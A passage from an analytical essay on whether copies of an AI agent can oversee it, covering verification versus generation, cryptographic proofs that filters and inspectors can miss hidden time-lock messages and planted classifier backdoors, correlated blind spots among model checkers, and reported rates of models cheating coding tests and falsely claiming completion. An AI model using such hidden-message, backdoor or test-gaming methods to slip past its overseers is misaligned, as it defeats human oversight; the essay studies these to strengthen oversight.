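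Large penalties also distort honest work. Saunders imagines an agent that must choose between analyzing Shakespeare and analyzing an obscure blog post. The agent might accidentally repeat one of the many people who have written about Shakespeare, so it picks the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. The agent also has a reason to prefer actions that would be especially hard to catch if they broke the rule. Saunders proposes adjusting the penalty using an estimated probability of detection, but acknowledges that this probability is hard to know.

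### Wentworth's argument and the option of refusing

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. People who have thought about P and NP often conclude that it is, he wrote, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conclusion may not hold for other problems.

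His counterexample is the task of producing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can do this by writing a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts, so there is no general way to check an answer.

One commenter replied that this is only a problem if the checker has to accept difficult cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one that measures 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, if somebody submits a program that looks for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one, the overseer doesn't have to work out whether it will halt. The overseer can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts, such as one with no loops.

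Refusing any action that lacks a certificate is a good answer to Wentworth's example, because many programs halt and come with an easy proof that they do, so an agent that has to supply the proof loses little. Another commenter suggested asking for a product of exactly two primes, but here too the agent can supply the primes. Both examples belong with the Sudoku and the first hash case, and the same rule works for all four.

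This doesn't work for the forbidden hashes, because an overseer that refuses every string it can't show to be innocent will refuse every string of coin tosses, and asking again only produces more of them. The same goes for the cat pictures. A commenter on Wentworth's post made this distinction, describing the question of whether a plan contains no hidden message as closer to coNP than to NP. The commenter thought that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be harder still, perhaps comparable to problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One such problem is working out who wins certain long games.

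Later in the thread, the first commenter argued that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Another participant answered that this is true only because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that if reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The first commenter replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of detection is enough to make delegation work. That seems right for a fraudster who fears being caught, but it is less reassuring for an agent in training, which can try many kinds of fraud and keep whichever kind escapes detection.

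The two nearly agreed on the facts about software. Making sure that a program has no security hole is very hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to inspect everything. Confirming a hole that somebody has pointed out is usually easy, and if the reasoning is hard to follow, that person can demonstrate the hole by breaking in. The first commenter had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. This commenter asked for an example of a flaw that remains hard to confirm after an explanation. The other participant replied that we would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common.

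The cheat in the oracle model is easy to check once it has been explained, because a single query confirms it. The model is still a problem for copy-assisted oversight, because no copy can supply the explanation. Optimism about software therefore depends on whether copies can find the flaws, and they are much more likely to find ordinary bugs, which leave evidence in the code, than a random 160-bit string. A third participant raised another problem. If an AI system keeps pointing out flaws and people keep fixing them until it finds no more, people still need a reason to believe that none are left.

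Wentworth later treated this dispute as central to his disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make delegating work to AI systems viable in a deep and general sense. That view fits poorly with Christiano's own 2016 example of a cheat that nobody could recognize. The two positions are compatible if such cheats are rare in the work people want to delegate, or if people can avoid the tasks that allow them.

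People often avoid such tasks by restricting what they accept. One participant in the thread gave the example of websites that don't let users submit HTML, the code that browsers turn into pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. They instead accept a simpler notation such as Markdown, which can express less and is much easier to make safe. Similarly, an overseer that needs a random string can generate the string itself and require the agent to use it. Arbital mentions making the agent generate its string in a provably random way, but expresses doubt that this would help with very different problems.

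Restricting the agent to outputs the overseer can check might defeat the purpose of using the agent. In the cat pictures, the overseer could replace the last digit of every color with a random one, which would destroy any message hidden there without visibly changing the picture. But the agent could then encode a shorter message in the number of whiskers or the angle of the tail. To close every such channel, the overseer would have to make all the choices itself, and it would no longer need the agent to draw the cat. For the essay, the overseer could require passages copied from an approved list of books, which it could check in seconds, but the essay would not be original.

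## What cryptography proves about undetectable flaws

The cryptographic results closest to Christiano's oracle model concern ordinary programs and neural networks, and some hold even when the overseer can read every weight. Each result assumes that some problem is too hard for any efficient algorithm. These assumptions are unproven, as is the existence of one-way functions.

"Efficient" again means polynomial time. If one copy of an agent runs in polynomial time, so do a thousand copies together. So if a theorem shows that no efficient detector can find a flaw, an overseer built from a thousand such copies can't find it either, unless the copies have something the theorem assumes the detector lacks, such as a secret key.

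### Hiding a request from a filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers can make an untrusted language model safe with a prompt filter, which rejects dangerous requests before they reach the model, and an output filter, which rejects dangerous answers.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle. Its maker can quickly produce both the puzzle and its solution, but anyone else can solve it only through a long computation, whose length the maker chooses. In the standard candidate, the solver must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can use them to compute the result much faster.

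In the proof of Theorem 1, a malicious user creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request so that only someone who solves the puzzle can read it. The user then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes text normally chooses each word partly at random, but the user's program replaces the random bits with the hidden material. Its prompts look like any others, but anyone who knows how the program works can recover the bits from the text. The model recovers them, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time or detect that the prompt contains one.

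Theorems 2 and 3 use secret keys instead of puzzles, and Theorem 4 moves the hidden message from the prompt to the answer.

| Theorem | Where the message hides | What the theorem assumes | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| 2 | Prompt | One-way functions exist | All efficient filters without the key that the model shares with the user |
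| 3 | Prompt | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters without the model's private key |
| 4 | Answer | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even ones that run longer than the model |

The first three theorems do not apply to an overseer that has the model's weights and as much computing power as the model. The overseer can run a copy on the suspicious prompt, with the same random bits as the original, and read the answer before anyone acts on it. The copy will solve the puzzle in Theorem 1 because the original can, and in Theorems 2 and 3 it has the key because the key is part of the model. The overseer doesn't need to find the key among the weights or get an honest assessment from the copy.

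Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. The theorem requires a watermark that survives the rewriting, but the model again has the key, so a copy of the model has it too.

Ball and colleagues assume that the filter is weaker than the model. If the two were equally powerful, they argue, developers could use the filter and discard the model, and would also have to explain how they had aligned the filter. Copy-assisted oversight uses a filter as powerful as the agent despite the resources this requires. Whether the copy is aligned matters more when the overseer relies on its advice than when the overseer only watches what it does. The overseer must still judge whether the resulting answer is harmful, which Theorem 4 addresses.

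### Answers that only nature can judge

According to Theorem 4, for every language model M whose answers vary enough, there is another model M' that takes about as long to run. The answers of M' are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the answers of M.

Ball and colleagues define harm by a "harmfulness oracle", a function that gives every answer a number, which is 0 if the answer is harmless and higher the worse it is. They suggest thinking of the oracle as nature or the environment, which reveals how much damage an answer does once somebody acts on it. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the oracle while running, although both may have been trained on labelled examples or an approximate description of it.

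In the proof, M' hides a harmful message in its answer the same way the malicious user hid one in a prompt. The oracle recovers the random bits from the answer, solves any time-lock puzzle it finds there, and scores the answer by the message inside. Solving the puzzle takes about 2^λ steps, where λ sets the level of security. If λ is 128, that is about 3 × 10^38 squarings, one after another. No computer could do this, but the proof still works because the oracle is a mathematical function, not a program.

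The run of M' that writes the answer chose the message and made the puzzle, so if it has the oracle's criterion for harm, it can distinguish its harmful answers from safe ones without consulting the oracle. A copy that sees only the finished answer can recover the random bits, but it can't do the same because it can't determine whether those bits contain a puzzle. If the first run discloses the two primes, the copy can use the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker and read the message almost at once. The primes are therefore a private fact, like the string z in Christiano's oracle model, and Theorem 4 does apply to an overseer whose copies lack the agent's random choices.

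Ball and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Theorem 4 barely supports this, because a filter with more computing power than the model still fails, and so does a copy of the model, which is equally intelligent. Both lack a record of the specific run. Ball and colleagues also cite the theorem against a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which an AI system that only explains and predicts would suggest experiments and a more powerful one would check them for danger. They are right that the more powerful system could miss something, but in the proof it would miss nothing if the first system handed over its random choices.

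An overseer that could read the code of M' would see that M' hides puzzles and could reject everything it wrote. This would work less well against a more general agent that could write both kinds of answer, because its weights would not show which kind it had written this time.

A bigger limitation is that the proof uses a standard of harm constructed to fit the hidden message, and nothing in it implies that any standard people actually hold behaves this way. A message that takes 10^38 steps to read without the primes does no damage unless someone who has them acts on it. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle could be easier, so that the oracle would take fewer steps to compute, but the theorem would then cover only faster filters. As an everyday example of an answer that is hard to judge, they give a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain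 characteristics. Reviewers could miss this, but they could also find it by counting which clients the plan would exclude, so it is not hidden in the way the theorem requires.

### Backdoors in a classifier

Cryptography matters more directly when the agent's action is a program. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell these changes to applicants. An agent that trains a classifier for an overseer is in the same position as the company.

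Their first construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone can check a signature. The backdoored classifier checks every input for a valid signature and gives the key holder's preferred answer when it finds one. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with access to all the weights. Testing on fresh data therefore won't reveal the backdoor, nor will a more elaborate series of queries, and seeing some signed inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Further training might not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

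The construction does nothing to hide the signature checker from someone who inspects the network, so an overseer might notice it and reject the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that some signature checks fit in a network only four layers deep, so the checker could be easy to overlook in a large network, although they do not claim to have proved this.

The second construction withstands inspection only for two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. One applies a cosine to each weighted sum (a method called random Fourier features), and the other applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from a clean network,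 assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding faint patterns in noise are hard. This defeats spectral methods, which look for suspicious directions in a network's statistics. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data doesn't rule out tampering either, unless it also covers the random numbers. The construction's weakness is that the key holder adds the same small change to each input they alter, so anyone who compares one altered input with its original learns the key.

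Both results apply to an overseer built from copies of the agent. The agent draws the key at random while it trains the classifier, and a copy that receives only the classifier cannot recover the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe ways of making a backdoor harmless without detecting it. The overseer could supply the random numbers for training and require the agent to prove that it used them. A copy of the agent could also repeat the training with the same numbers and compare the results, which would roughly double the computation. This works if the agent only carries out a training procedure that the overseer has chosen. It is much harder to apply if the agent also designs the procedure, as experts are often hired to do.

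The overseer could also run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, which cancels the effect of any change to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

The 2022 proof for readable weights covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Later researchers have tried to hide backdoors in larger networks. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended undetectability to arbitrary neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behavior was the original.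 This kind of obfuscation remains impractical. Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and built backdoors that no efficient search can trigger. However, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), their method doesn't fully hide the backdoor from someone who can read the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger kind of concealment, which would hold even against a detector with unlimited computing power.

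### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

The bank may not need to know whether its classifier has a backdoor, provided it can recognize an application that triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this task into a game:

1. An attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f that answers yes or no.
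2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that gives a different answer at x* but disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ at a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess.

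If the defender has unlimited computing power, how reliably it can detect a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The highest achievable confidence is about 1 − VC × ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and the VC × ε term is accurate up to a constant factor. For a class with a VC dimension of a million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the best defender would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, up to that factor.

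The defender can win by training several new functions on random samples of the suspect function's answers and taking a majority vote. The samples rarely include inputs that the attacker changed, so the vote usually reproduces f. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the input being checked, the defender flags that input.

This can take exponential time, but some classes have efficient defenses. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect it. For some classes, such as decision trees, defense is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, the tree has to check many bits to single them out, so an input that triggers the backdoor will almost always reach an unusually deep leaf.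 In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random string of bits has less than a one in a billion chance of reaching a leaf 40 or more levels down. The defender only has to check how deep the input went, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

The negative result concerns circuits, which are programs built from simple logical operations and are roughly as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, reverses its answer at one input, the trigger, and obfuscates the program. Even with the program's full code and the trigger, the defender does barely better than guessing whether the answer was reversed. Copies of the attacker do no better, because the original function depends on a key that the attacker drew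 at random and the copies don't have. A defender with the key could compute the original answer at the trigger and see that the program's answer differs.

The positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. A real agent might choose its own trigger, so these results give an overseer less assurance than they seem to. This doesn't weaken the negative result, because there the attacker wins even with a random trigger.

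### Whether contrived examples matter

No trained system is known to have produced any of these constructions by itself, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the circuits and the backdoored classifiers still refute the claim that copies can recognize every exploit an agent can generate, because one counterexample is enough, however odd it is. The proofs don't establish how often such exploits would occur in practice.

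Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses can become real. They cite a type of bug in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when a thief used it to steal more than $60 million. The example shows that a motivated attacker may use an obscure weakness, which is a good reason to take the theorems seriously. But people look for bugs like that because there is money to steal, and the example doesn't show whether training would produce an agent that looks for one.

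The Alignment Research Center takes a similar view in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which compares a backdoored function to a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. It thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit. But it also points out that trained networks are already largely unintelligible to researchers, so a network could hide a trigger by less precise means. It suggests that defenders could compensate by using information about how the model was produced, much as the key exposes the altered circuit.

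A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also limits what training can hide. It covers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule for recognizing triggers that the attacker can install this way, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

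Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The defender needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get before the first attack.

This result makes it less likely that ordinary training on labelled examples would accidentally install a backdoor of cryptographic strength. It doesn't restrict an agent that builds one deliberately, because such an agent may control the random numbers or write the weights directly, as the attackers in the other papers do. Building the signature-based backdoor would not require unusual skill, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it is simple enough to be a practical attack.

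An agent would still need a reason to plant a backdoor. Cheating saved effort in Christiano's oracle model, but a backdoor takes extra work, because the agent has to train a working classifier and then hide something in it. If the overseer can't tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one, both earn the same rating, and even a slight penalty for effort would favor the clean one. An agent that cares only about its ratings therefore has no reason to plant a backdoor unless someone will use it to raise them. An agent with other aims might plant one anyway, and the ratings would do almost nothing to discourage it.

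## Flaws that training finds and no copy knows about

An agent knows about a backdoor it plants, but training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can also teach the agent an exploit that nobody knows about.

Suppose a man sells many houses and varies what he does before each survey. He notices that surveyors value houses more highly when he has just painted the walls, so he starts painting every house. He has never thought about damp, and he believes that fresh paint makes a house better. Some of the walls he paints are damp, and the surveyors miss it. Questioning him or his twin about his methods would not help them find it.

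An agent in his position has no private fact to disclose. A copy given all of its notes would also think the action was good. The symmetry argument doesn't apply here because it covers only exploits the agent chooses deliberately.

### Who is attacking the overseer

In an online discussion of an essay by Christiano on designing rewards, one participant hoped that an overseer could see attacks coming if it was smarter than the agent and had some access to the agent's thinking. Another participant objected that this doesn't help if the attack comes from the training process. The agent might be thinking about something unrelated to the overseer that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. It would think this way only because training favored whatever earned high ratings, so an overseer that read its thoughts would find no plan to deceive anyone.

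The discussion also gives the example of someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks who tries various ways of protecting a network. One method happens to stop the detector from registering attacks, so the network looks safe and the person uses that method much more.

Another participant agreed that the concern was real but expected the most worrying attacks to come from the agent, since a training algorithm is much less clever than the model it trains. This participant also expected training to change a model slowly, so that a team built on an earlier version could inspect later versions, spot a developing attack and restart training from just before it. The commenter answered that even a simple search will eventually find every attack with enough computing power, and that future training methods might make sudden jumps. When asked what looking for attacks would involve, the other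 participant said that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

The two eventually realized they had been picturing different schemes. One had in mind a model that learns its answers by imitation, with ratings used only to make it transparent. The commenter had in mind a model that also learns its answers from ratings, and thought this much more dangerous because training could exploit so many kinds of flaws in how answers are evaluated.

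The commenter seems right that an attack does not require a clever attacker. A moth does not know that its wings match the bark it rests on, but birds still overlook it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* likewise notes that the adversary might in practice be a fairly stupid optimization process such as gradient descent. The other participant's argument is stronger against flaws that develop over many small steps than against flaws that the agent can find by chance in a single trial.

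### How many exploits get through

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the overseer is up against. Suppose that a fraction q of the actions an agent might try are exploits. In N trials, training meets about qN of them. The overseer examines each action by trying m lines of criticism, such as asking whether a plan would still work if prices rose. Each line has a probability r of exposing the flaw. If the lines succeed or fail independently, the probability that the overseer catches a given exploit is

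1 − (1 − r)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−rm)

In both cases below, q is one in a million and N is 100 million:

| | Flaw that few criticisms expose | Flaw that many criticisms expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits met | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that one criticism exposes the flaw (r) | 10^-9 | 10^-3 |
| Criticisms per action (m) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of catching each exploit | 0.1% | Over 99.99% |
| Exploits missed, on average | 99.9 | 0.005 |

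The overseer does a hundred times as much work in the first case as in the second and still misses almost everything. To do as well as in the second case, it would have to try ten billion criticisms of every action.

In this model, copies can keep up with training only if r is not too small compared with q. Having the same weights doesn't guarantee this, because the agent only has to produce an action that scores well, whereas the copy has to think of the criticism that shows what is wrong with it. Even if r equals q, the overseer needs ten million criticisms of each action to be nearly certain of catching an exploit, and it has to catch all 100 exploits because training needs only one to get through.

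An exploit that gets past the overseer may become common. Suppose it earns a higher rating than honest work, and each round of training doubles the odds that the agent chooses it over honest work. If it starts at one action in a million, it will make up about half of the agent's actions after 20 rounds and 99.9% after 30. If it earns the same rating as honest work, training does not favor it.

But a common exploit also gives the overseer more chances to notice it. If the overseer has a 0.1% chance of noticing an exploit each time it occurs, it will almost certainly notice it at least once in 10,000 occurrences. If it then tells every copy what to look for, they only have to confirm the flaw, which is a good reason to keep a record of the flaws found during training. None of this helps if the copies would miss the flaw every time.

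### Blind spots that all the copies share

Suppose that a share s of flaws lies in a shared blind spot, a class of flaws that every copy misses for the same reason. Each copy misses any other flaw with probability e, independently of the other copies. If k copies examine an action and the overseer rejects it when any of them finds the flaw, the share of flaws that gets through is

s + (1 − s)e^k

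With s = 0.01 and e = 0.3, this gives:

| Copies | Flaws that get through | Share of these in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 27% |
| 6 | 1.07% | 93% |
| 12 | 1.00% | Over 99.9% |

The first six copies are very useful, but adding six more does almost nothing. If 100 exploits come up during training, there is about a two in three chance that at least one gets past all six copies, and probably no additional copy would catch it.

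Real flaws vary in how likely a copy is to catch them, so they don't divide neatly into those that every copy misses and those that every copy is equally likely to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives each flaw its own probability α of getting past a single check. The share of flaws that get past k checks is then the average of α^k. As k grows, this share falls more slowly than it would if every flaw had the same α, because the flaws that survive the early checks are mostly those with a high α.

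In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong, and a check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, about 6 in every million answers that passed ten of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between two checks of the same wrong answer, about 18 in every thousand would be wrong, roughly 3,000 times as many. If the checks also reject some good answers, adding more checks can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because answers with hard-to-catch flaws may pass more often than good ones. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but the effect follows from the mathematics whenever some flaws are harder to catch than others.

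Developers can estimate the correlation by having copies check each known error twice. The size of the blind spot is much harder to measure. A flaw that copies miss 95% of the time will get past ten checks in a row about 60% of the time, so developers can easily mistake it for one that copies always miss. They also need a collection of the agent's errors to test the copies on, and that collection can't include flaws that neither the developers nor the copies can see.

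Han advises using checkers that differ from the agent, for example by coming from another model family or relying on another source of evidence. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four checkers with independent blind spots reduced the share of errors that got through from 76% to 40% and the remaining error rate from 25% to 14%. Having a perfect judge audit a random 40% of the items lowered the error rate only to 22%, because most audits fell on items where the checkers had no blind spot. Copies of a single model can't have independent blind spots, so following Han's advice would weaken the case for symmetry.

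### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model should share at least as many blind spots as models from different companies do. Most of the evidence is about different models, and it suggests that even those often fail in the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a collection of answers from 349 models, the average was 42%, where random guessing would give 13%. In a second collection, from 71 models, the average was 60%, where random guessing would give 33%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

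Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did models of similar size. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and size. This suggests that replacing both the agent and the overseer with better models may make their remaining errors more alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

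κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If chance would produce 80% agreement and the models agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.5. The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

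Shared mistakes also distort judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). Kim and colleagues found that such errors can arise because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Language models may also favor their own output for other reasons.

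More recent work suggests that using judges from several companies doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examined models that judge which of two answers is better, reports that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Kim and colleagues had found that sharing a company raised agreement on errors, but by only about two percentage points in the smaller collection. Han cites Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

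The consequences depend on how the overseer combines its helpers' opinions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. An overseer that can confirm a flaw once a helper points it out needs only one helper to find it, so it might come much closer to 98.4% than to 84.3%. The legal test included no such confirmation, and some of the lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

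Other studies have looked for questions that every model gets wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, about 1.3%. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six others 36 of them did. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 science problems. It classed four of the six, about 2% of all the problems, as genuine shared errors and traced each to a convention or rule of thumb that the models had in common. On one chemistry problem, for instance, they all followed the habit of reporting heat per mole.

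These shares are close to the 1% in the example above, but they may be a poor guide to an overseer in training. Examiners wrote these questions to test knowledge, and nobody selected them to fool the models. Training selects actions by the overseer's rating, so flaws in the blind spot may start out rare among the agent's actions and become common. Answering a question is also different from examining someone else's work, and Goel and colleagues note that their study, which measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, doesn't establish causation.

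Using models that differ can be useful as well as safer. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the stronger model improved more when the two were less alike at the start. A weaker model with different knowledge can correct some of the stronger one's mistakes, whereas a copy of the stronger model has no new knowledge to add.

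### Where the remaining mistakes lie

If training penalizes the mistakes that reviewers catch, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers miss. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) apply this to a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

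The argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. An agent trained on human feedback for such tasks learns to produce research that looks correct to its raters, so its errors will resemble the ones they don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make and that reviewers would not think to check for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

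Many errors are still relatively easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. They expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check. They base this expectation on an argument about where training leads, not on experimental observation.

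Undetected flaws can make up a larger share of the flaws that remain without becoming more numerous. In the example with six copies, oversight catches about 99 of every 100 flaws, and an agent that stops making those mistakes does better work overall. The danger is that reviewers who find few flaws may conclude that few are left. Training can then make a remaining flaw common if it is rewarded more than honest work.

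Shared assumptions also cause trouble when someone combines results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading for reasons of its own. If these were the only risks, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If there is also a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and undermines all of them, the blind-spot formula, applied to papers instead of copies, gives a chance of at least 5%.

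In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also doubt that breaking the work into smaller questions, as iterated amplification does, would be enough, since some of those questions still need difficult judgment and somebody has to combine the correlated answers. They suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. This would be a useful test of deliberate deception, but an agent told to hide errors may hide different ones from those that training would select.

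### Matching the overseer against the whole search

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks when an overseer is better informed than the process it oversees. He accepts that selecting from a large number of computations may turn up one that tricks the overseer, but argues that the overseer should then be better informed than the entire process, including the selection.

An example shows why this could help. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 50 points, and the overseer's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest-rated plan will score about 82. An overseer that saw only this plan might believe the score. If it knew that the plan was rated highest of 1,000 equally good ones, and how unreliable its ratings were, it would lower the score to 50. Christiano's perfect reasoner makes this correction automatically, because its rating uses everything it knows,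 including how the action was chosen.

Shared blind spots are harder to correct for. The overseer may know that it misses 1% of flaws, but if it doesn't know which actions contain them, it can only lower all its ratings by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The history of training might help it choose which actions to examine more closely, such as an odd kind that was once very rare and became common because it scored well. But a genuine discovery could become common in the same way, so the overseer would still have to work out why the action scores well.

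If training involves 100 million trials, an overseer that literally matched the whole process by repeating the search before giving a rating would need 100 million runs of the agent for that rating alone. Christiano wants an overseer only slightly more powerful than the process it judges, so the overseer would have to use the original search as a guide. He suggests training the overseer's assistants alongside the agent, with access to its weights and internal activity throughout training, and letting them consult individual training examples.

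This would give the assistants far more than a copy that sees only the finished action. Christiano still thought that none of his practical suggestions would plausibly be enough without additional mechanisms. He was fairly optimistic about cases where one process designs another for reasons the overseer can follow, but much more worried about opaque computations that training keeps because they work. His standard requires only that we have no reason to expect the process to trick the overseer. He accepted that a process might still do so by luck, for example by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. A search with 100 million trials has many chances to be lucky, so the overseer has to understand what the search selected for as well as the action it produced.

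## Letting the overseer see how the action was made

The cheat in Christiano's oracle model works because the overseer sees only the finished action and has to guess how the agent made it. An obvious repair is to also show the overseer how the agent produced the action. Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything the agent knows about the action under review. Taylor et al. (2016) listed it among eight research topics that looked tractable at the time. A solution would make the overseer at least as well informed as the agent, which is the condition that made the symmetry argument work for perfect reasoners.

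### Replaying the run

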